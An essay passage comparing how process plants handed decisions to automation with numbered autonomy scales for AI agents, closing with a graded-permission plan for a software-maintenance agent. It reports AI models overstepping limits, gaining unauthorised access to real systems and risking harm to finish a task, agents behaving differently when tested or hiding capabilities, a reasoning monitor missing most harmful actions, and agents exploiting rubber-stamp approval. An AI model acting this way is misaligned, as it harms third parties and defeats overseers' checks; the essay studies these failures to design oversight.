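On this scale, 400 energy and chemical executives surveyed by Schneider Electric rated their companies at an average of 3.52. At a November 2025 conference of NAMUR, an association of automation users in the process industries, most participants put themselves at level 2 of a similar scale. The groups and the scales differ, but the people who look after control systems seem to rate them lower than the executives do. The survey also equates a target of 4.02 with "80% autonomy", which treats each level as an equal step towards full autonomy. The definitions don't support equal steps, since going from level 4 to level 5 means handling every unforeseen situation.

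A single autonomy level also describes real equipment poorly, because one column can be at level 4 for a pump, level 2 for its steam and level 0 for a start-up after a power cut. The ENEOS controller makes thousands of unaided decisions a month, but it was built to move two valves during normal operation. A simple circuit that starts a spare pump when the first one fails matches the example for level 4 and involves no learning.

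Vakhnovskyi's own four-level version, for greenhouse climate control, is more specific about what the software may do. At level 1 the software only raises alerts, and at level 2 it recommends changes. At level 3 it may change the temperature by up to 2 °C from the grower's plan and the humidity by up to 5%, but it may not change the day length, because the effect on the plants is irreversible. Level 4 is available only after three complete growth cycles with documented results. The scales for industrial plants leave each company to decide which settings the software may change and what evidence is needed to move up a level.

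### Rules on AI in industrial control

None of these scales is a legal requirement. The firmest rule for a process plant is still the IEC 61511 requirement to keep safety functions separate from ordinary control. ACHEMA's report recommends the same separation for autonomous plants, so that learned software may optimise within operating limits while independent equipment prevents dangerous conditions. Yokkaichi and Fadhili both kept their existing safety functions when they added learned control.

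In 2024, ISO and IEC published a technical report on the use of AI in safety functions, TR 5469, *Functional safety and AI systems*. It distinguishes AI that forms part of a safety function from AI that is outside it but can still affect it, and from AI that can have no effect. It also covers whether existing safety standards are enough to develop and review the technology. A controller like the one at Yokkaichi would probably count as outside the safety function but able to affect it, because a bad valve movement could trigger the shutdown system. The report is informative and sets no requirements, but ISO and IEC have been developing a successor, TS 22440, that is meant to set them.

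In December 2025 the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and partner agencies in several countries issued *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology*. Operational technology means the computers that run physical equipment. The agencies ask infrastructure operators to understand the risks of AI, consider whether a given use is justified, govern and test it, and keep human oversight and a way to fail safely. They advise against letting language models make safety decisions. The guidance is voluntary. The agencies treat AI partly as a security problem, since a controller that sends plant data to an outside service gives attackers a new route into the plant's systems.

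The European Union's AI Act, which is binding, classes AI as high-risk when it serves as a safety component in running critical digital infrastructure, road traffic, or the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity. Suppliers of such systems must manage risks, keep records and design the systems so that people can oversee and stop them. An amendment postponed these duties from August 2026 to 2 December 2027, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in certain regulated products (The National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, July 2026). Chemical production is not on the list of critical infrastructure, so a European copy of the butadiene column, with a learned controller for its valves and a conventional shutdown system, would probably not be high-risk under that heading.

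## What the history implies for autonomy levels for AI agents

An AI agent is software, usually built on a language model, that acts through tools, such as by running code, changing files or sending messages. Companies that use agents have to decide which actions an agent may take without asking, much as refineries once had to decide which setpoints a computer could change. Researchers have proposed numbered autonomy scales to help with that decision. Many of these scales give an agent a single level, but a single level describes an automated plant poorly.

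### Scales for people and machines

*TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) traces most of the scales to a ten-level one that Sheridan and Verplank proposed in 1978 for controlling undersea equipment from a distance. At the lowest levels the person decides, and the computer at most offers or suggests options. At level 5 the computer carries out its suggestion if the person approves, and at level 6 the person has a limited time to stop it. At level 7 the computer acts and then always reports to the person, at level 8 it reports only if asked, and at level 9 it decides whether to report. At level 10 it acts without regard to the person.

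On the example column, a printed recommendation to raise the steam to 11 tonnes per hour would be at about level 4. A supervisory computer that changes the setpoint itself would be at level 7 if it prints every change, and at level 8 if it reports changes only when the operator asks.

In 2000 Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens divided automation into four functions: gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. Each function can be automated to a different level, so a system can be highly automated in collecting readings and hardly at all in acting on them. But the four functions are stages of one decision and don't cover who sets the limits or who may act in an emergency. Two plants with the same level for every function could differ in both.

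The best-known scale for AI agents comes from Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*. It has five levels, named after the user's role:

| Level | User's role | What the user does |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Operator | Plans and directs the work, and asks for help when needed |
| 2 | Collaborator | Shares the planning and the work, and can take over at any time |
| 3 | Consultant | Gives feedback and preferences while the agent leads |
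| 4 | Approver | Resolves blockages and approves consequential actions |
| 5 | Observer | Watches, with only an emergency off-switch |

Feng and colleagues treat autonomy as a design choice separate from capability. A developer can make a very capable agent ask for approval before every step, or let a weak one run unattended on a simple task. Process plants support this view, since the simple circuit that starts a spare pump does so without an operator's approval.

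But predictive control does not fit any one of these five levels. The controller on the example column changes the steam every minute without approval, as a level 5 agent would. The operator can still take over the steam at any time, as at level 2, while a level 3 user may already have no direct way to do so. On this scale, people lose the power to intervene as they stop approving actions, but plants have treated the two separately since the first supervisory computers.

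Level numbers also mean different things on different scales, so a company's promise to keep its agents "at level 3" means little unless it names the scale. *Defining AI Agents* (2026) sets several scales side by side. One of them, by Morris and colleagues, calls the AI a "consultant" at level 2, whereas Feng and colleagues call the user a "consultant" at level 3. Mirsky (2025), in *Artificial Intelligent Disobedience*, adapts the levels for self-driving cars into a scale from 0 to 5, and *An Autonomy Aware Metamodel for Human AI Collaboration in Software Engineering* (2026) has levels from 0 to 4.

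Official guidance has adopted gradual promotion, but without a standard set of levels. In 2026 the Australian Cyber Security Centre and five partner agencies from the United States, Canada, New Zealand and Britain recommended "graduated autonomy", in which organisations evaluate agents continuously and use the results to expand or withdraw access. For now, the agencies advise using agents only for low-risk tasks that do not involve sensitive data. Britain's agency published interim advice on 20 August and is still preparing formal guidance, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Urges Stronger Controls for Agentic AI Systems*.

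### The handovers side by side

| Handover | What moved | Evidence required | What limited it | Fallback | Incident or standard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervisory control, from 1959 | Choice of setpoints | Tests on plant records, then days or weeks of printed advice | Constraints in the program | Separate controllers hold the last setpoints | Makers' and owners' own rules |
| Direct digital control, from 1962 | Valve movements | Trials on live plants | Stored limits for each loop | Valves hold position, then manual stations or back-up controllers | Users' target of 99.95% availability |
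| Predictive control, from 1973 | Several setpoints together | Plant test, simulation, predictions checked on the live plant | Limits from operators and engineers | Control loops continue in automatic | Vendors' manuals |
| Alarms | Diagnosis and response, back to operators | Written reason and response for each alarm | Time available and number of alarms | Automatic trip, if there is one | Milford Haven, 1994; EEMUA 191; ISA-18.2 |
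| Safety shutdown | Emergency action | Calculated reliability and regular tests | A few actions chosen in advance | A safe state, such as a closed steam valve | IEC 61508 and 61511; Buncefield, 2005 |
| Automated start-ups | Steps between plant states | Documented procedure and tests | Conditions for each step | Hold, or return to a stopped state | ISA-106, 2023 |
| Learned control at Yokkaichi, 2022 | Two valves | Simulation, six months of advice, 35-day trial | Rules and trips outside the controller | Operators adjust the valves by hand | Separation under IEC 61511 |

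Most of these handovers lasted, and companies rarely publish accounts of the ones they abandoned. The table shows what successful projects had in common, but not whether those practices caused the success. Outside standards also cover alarms and shutdown much more fully than optimisation, where a mistake usually cost the owner money and harmed nobody else. An agent with internet access can harm strangers, so its owner's interest in avoiding losses is a weaker safeguard.

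### One grade for the whole agent

Each row of the table describes the transfer of a particular decision, usually under particular conditions. Giving an agent or a distillation column a single autonomy level hides which decisions were transferred and under what conditions.

Even people who know a machine well can disagree about its overall level of automation. *Status of Accelerator Automation in the Community* (Reimann, Miyahara and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of particle accelerators that used a scale from 0 to 5 and received 29 complete responses. Two people independently rated each of two accelerators, for the present and for two future dates. The two ratings differed by one level in four of the six comparisons. The sample is tiny, and four of the comparisons involved forecasts, but a difference of one level can decide whether a machine needs an operator.

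A likely reason, given in *Differences between Industrial Models of Autonomy and Systemic Models of Autonomy* (Lodwich, 2016), is that a general autonomy level wrongly implies that a machine is equally capable at every task. A robot may plan a route well and still be helpless when a wheel gets stuck. The paper is an opinion piece, but it also reports that the US Department of Defense had warned against putting effort into such scales because they did not improve performance.

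A single autonomy level is easiest to justify as a ceiling. Feng and colleagues propose "autonomy certificates", in which an outside body states the highest level at which an agent may operate with a given model, set of tools and environment. A buyer could read the certificate quickly, and other companies' agents could check it. But it is hard to choose a ceiling for an agent with mixed duties. An agent that mostly sorts documents but sometimes makes payments might be certified at level 4 because of the sorting, and the certificate would then cover the payments too. Limiting the agent to level 2 because of the payments would mean that someone has to supervise the sorting.

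Several proposals from 2026 grade actions instead. Liu and Liu (2026), in *From Decision Support to Delegated Clinical Action*, assign a level from A0 to A4 to each pairing of a medical task and an action. An important boundary lies between A2, where a clinician authorises each case, and A3, where the software may act without case-by-case authorisation. Liu and Liu add that a hospital may have good reason to stay at A1 or A2. Zeltser (2026), in *The Security Autonomy Matrix*, gives each security workflow a row that records its level, the person who is responsible for it and the date the permission expires.

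Under detailed grading, an agent with 12 kinds of action and three operating states needs 36 decisions, and somebody has to keep them current. A company can reduce the number by grouping actions with similar consequences, as the World Economic Forum's *AI Agents in Action* (2026) does with its categories of permitted, conditional and prohibited actions.

### Advice before action

Supervisory computers and the controller at Yokkaichi only advised operators at first, before they were allowed to act. Predictive controllers usually skipped this period and still succeeded, so it was not essential. But it was an easy way to find mistakes while a person could still stop them.

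An agent's advice is harder to judge than a recommended valve setting. An engineer can assess a valve opening of 55% on its own, but a software repair may take 40 steps, each depending on the result of the one before. An engineer who approves the plan still does not know what the agent will do if step 12 fails. A trial therefore needs a further stage in which the agent carries out whole tasks on a copy of the system.

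Feng and colleagues suggest an "assisted evaluation" that could be part of this stage. The agent first attempts a set of tasks alone. If it falls short of a chosen success rate, a person gives approvals in the next round, then advice, then more direct help, until the agent reaches the target. This identifies the least help the agent needs. But the procedure would place an agent that succeeds alone at level 5, even though Feng and colleagues argue in the same paper that capability should not determine autonomy. The result is more useful as an upper limit on the autonomy a company should consider than as a reason to grant that autonomy.

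### Limits the agent cannot change

Predictive controllers work within limits that people set, and separate equipment shuts the plant down. The six cyber security agencies recommend much the same for agents. They say the people who design or run the system, not the agent, should decide which actions need approval. The agent should also be unable to change its own permissions or write to the logs of its actions. The World Economic Forum prefers controls that engineers can observe and enforce at the level of the whole system, with stricter ones for irreversible actions.

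Mirsky argues that agents should sometimes disobey, as a guide dog does when its owner tries to step in front of a car. Letting an agent refuse a dangerous order is compatible with outside limits, because it adds a veto without removing any. Mirsky goes further at level 4, where a warehouse robot might break through its fence to carry explosives away from a fire. That could save lives if the robot has understood the situation, but otherwise a robot carrying explosives is loose outside the fence. Plants accept that a trip will sometimes be wrong because they do not trust the optimiser to recognise the exceptions, and there is so far little reason to trust agents more.

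### What users allow in practice

A plant's documents could show a controller in full use when operators had narrowed its limits so far that it could do almost nothing. Agents often have more autonomy in practice than their documents show, because users give up checks that the product offers.

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) analyzed usage records from Claude Code, the company's programming agent. By default, the user has to approve each action. Users with fewer than 50 sessions turned on automatic approval for everything in about 20% of sessions, and by 750 sessions the share was over 40%. More experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in around 9% of turns (the work that follows one instruction), compared with 5% for users with about 10 sessions.

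Anthropic interprets this as a change in how people supervise, from approving each step to watching and stepping in. That is plausible, and it resembles the move from setting valves by hand to supervising a controller. But the interruption rate does not measure how many mistakes the user missed. In a later Anthropic study, *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026), one instruction set off about ten actions on average. If that holds for experienced users, interrupting 9% of turns means roughly one interruption per 110 actions.

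The later study covered about 400,000 sessions from October 2025 to April 2026. A language model read each session, listed the significant decisions and attributed each to the person or the agent. People made about 70% of the decisions about what to do, but only 20% of those about how to do it. This is close to the division of work in predictive control, except that Claude Code's users mostly arrived at it session by session, without an engineering study.

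The February study also sampled 998,481 actions by agents that other companies had built on Anthropic's models. About 80% appeared to come from agents with at least one safeguard, 73% appeared to have some human involvement, and 0.8%, or about 8,000 actions, appeared irreversible. Human involvement fell from 87% of actions on the simplest tasks to 67% on the most complex. Approving every step becomes impractical as the number of steps grows, as it did in process plants.

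These figures come from a single supplier, Anthropic, which benefits when customers use its agents more and which used its own models to do the classifying. It also could not see checks that customers carried out elsewhere. The study is still better evidence than a product's default settings, which would have suggested that every action waited for approval.

### Staff and skill

The right to take over an agent's work is useful only if somebody notices the problem, understands it and has time to act. The World Economic Forum warns that agents can act faster than people can review them, and that reviewers get tired and start deferring to the software. It suggests rotating the people who approve actions and testing them with cases whose right answer is known. Feng and colleagues call thoughtless approval "rubber stamping", and add that an agent whose goals conflict with its user's could exploit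 it to gain more freedom.

Anthropic's later study gives some idea of how much skill matters, using its model's ratings of each user's expertise in the task at hand. Sessions with novices reached verified success, such as passing tests, 15% of the time, compared with 28% to 33% for users with intermediate or greater expertise. When a session ran into trouble, novices gave up without producing any code 19% of the time, compared with 5% to 7% for everyone else. The study accounted for the type and value of the work, but it compared different people, so it has the same weakness as Bainbridge's evidence on how skill fades.

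### Where the comparison breaks down

The column's controller can change two setpoints within known ranges. Engineers have tested how the column responds, and the controller's task will be the same next year. An agent that can run any command has no complete list of actions, its task may change with every instruction, and nobody has a tested model of everything it can affect. Engineers can write the column's flooding limit as one inequality, but there is no similar formula for "do not damage other people's systems".

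A company can make the problem more like a plant's by giving the agent fewer tools. Feng and colleagues distinguish what an agent can do from how far it works without supervision, and a company can restrict what the agent can do even where it wants little supervision. The certificates they propose would lapse when the tools, the model or the environment changed. Limiting the tools helps with a narrow job, such as updating a price list, but helps much less when a company uses an agent because nobody can specify the steps in advance, which is when the World Economic Forum recommends agents.

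Agents also often lack a safe state. Closing the steam valve stops the column from boiling, but stopping an agent halfway through moving customer records may leave some in the old system, some in the new and some in both. Nobody can recall an email after a customer has read it. The highest level on Reimann and colleagues' accelerator scale requires a machine that can reach a safe state by itself when a fault needs physical repair. Plants have not always had a safe state either, as shown by the reactor that overheated while its computer held every output unchanged. The best response is to build a way to reverse an action before giving an agent the authority to take it, and to keep human approval for actions that can't be reversed.

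The hardest difference to deal with is that an agent may recognise a test. A PID controller responds to an error the same way whether or not it is being tested. According to the six agencies, agents based on language models may behave differently during an evaluation, and some AI systems have given false information or hidden what they can do. Successful tests, which are good evidence about a controller, are therefore weaker evidence about an agent that can tell a test from real work, and running more of them does not fix this.

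In September 2026 Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents in which its models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' real systems. All four happened during cyber security exercises that an outside partner had built. The models' instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a configuration mistake had connected the models to the internet. Anthropic found that the models tended to dismiss or misread evidence that the systems were real, and that they were willing to risk harm to complete the task.

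One model stopped as soon as it concluded that its surroundings were real, although it continued in most reruns started from earlier points. Another recognised that its target was a real company but assumed the company was part of the exercise. In the most serious case, Claude Mythos 5 repeatedly described its surroundings as simulated despite clear evidence that they were real.

Anthropic's testing before release had not indicated misbehaviour this severe. Afterwards the company built a simulated version of the exercise, in which Claude Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in 82% of runs. Two newer models did so in 31% and 33% of runs, and only after correctly stating that the situation was simulated. These rates are of little use for predicting behaviour in ordinary use, because the exercise called for an attack and an automated tester was trying to provoke bad behaviour. They do show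 why a simulator may not reliably measure restraint. An agent may cause harm because it thinks nothing is real, or behave well because it thinks someone is grading it.

The company also had to revise its first account, from July, which had described the incidents as closer to operational failures, largely because the models had written that they were in a simulation. By September it thought it had relied too heavily on what the models said they believed. It found no attempt to conceal evidence, so an agent's report can mislead even when the agent hides nothing. As with the level transmitter at Texas City, people need an independent source to check the report against, which for an agent means a record of its actions that it did not write.

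A monitor that read Claude Mythos 5's reasoning along with its actions flagged only about 1% of the actions in the most serious incident. When it saw only the actions and their results, it flagged about half. The monitor was a separate program, but when it read the reasoning it shared a source of error with the model, like an alarm connected to the same blocked tap as the controller.

Anthropic investigated its own products, and the research organisation METR has agreed to conduct an independent inquiry. The incidents involved models without the safeguards of the released versions. A search of about 481 million records found no other case as severe. The incidents are evidence that such failures can happen and that tests can miss them, but they don't establish how often the failures happen.

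### An agent that maintains software

Suppose a company sells train tickets online and wants an agent to maintain the software. The figures below are invented. The company grades five functions separately:

| Function | At the start | After promotion | Evidence needed | Trigger for demotion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reading | Code and error logs | Selected customer records, with names removed | Three months of access records with no attempt to go further | Any attempt to read something outside the list |
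| Proposing | Drafts fixes for faults that engineers are also fixing | Drafts fixes alone, for an engineer to approve | 300 drafts compared with the engineers' own fixes, with every rejection recorded | More than 10% of the last 50 drafts rejected |
| Testing | Runs tests that an engineer starts, on an isolated copy | Starts its own tests on the copy | 200 runs in which its reports match separate logs | One false report or one outside connection |
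| Reversing | Recommends restoring the previous version | Restores it without asking | 30 rehearsals, some of them interrupted halfway | One failed reversal |
| Releasing | None | Releases one kind of minor change | 300 approved releases of that kind without a serious fault | One serious fault, or a new model or tool |

Read access is limited because logs can contain passwords and text from outsiders may include instructions meant to mislead the agent. Before every test run, a separate program needs to confirm that the copy is cut off from the internet, since the agent's own conclusion about where it is running does not count as confirmation.

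The company lets the agent reverse releases before it lets the agent make them, so that the agent can already undo a release when it starts making its own. Permission to reverse also depends on the state of the system. Restoring the previous version is normally safe, but if a release has begun to convert stored bookings into a new format, the old version may be unable to read them. During a conversion, the agent may only pause the work and call an engineer.

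The 300 clean releases are weaker evidence than they look. If one release in 100 caused a serious fault, there would still be about a 5% chance of seeing none in 300. At 100 releases a week, that rate would mean an average of one serious fault a week. The company can accept this for the wording of help pages, where a serious fault is a misleading sentence that someone soon corrects.

Payments are different. Suppose engineers change the payment code 260 times a year and the company will accept one serious fault in ten years, or 1 in 2,600 changes. To show with the same confidence that the agent meets this limit, the company would need about 7,800 releases without a serious fault, which would take 30 years. If separate software released each change to a few customers first and caught nine in ten serious faults, the agent could cause one in 260 changes, and the company would need about 780 such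 releases, or three years' worth. This holds only if the separate software does not miss the same faults as the agent. An engineer approves every payment change until the company has evidence both that the agent's fault rate is low enough and that the software catches the faults the agent misses.

Approval also requires enough reviewers. If the agent drafts 20 changes a day and each takes 15 minutes to review, the reviews take five hours. At 60 drafts a day they take 15 hours, which is full-time work for two engineers. The company therefore caps the number of drafts at what its engineers can review. It also occasionally adds a draft with a known fault. If reviewers miss too many of these, the company stops counting their approvals as evidence for promoting the agent to a higher autonomy level.

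Every permission expires after six months unless a named engineer renews it. When the agent gets a new model or tool, its releases immediately require approval again, and its other functions go through a shorter version of their original trials. Engineers write a tenth of the fixes themselves and restore the service by hand in a drill every three months. If no one on duty has passed a recent drill, the agent may propose and test changes but may not release them.
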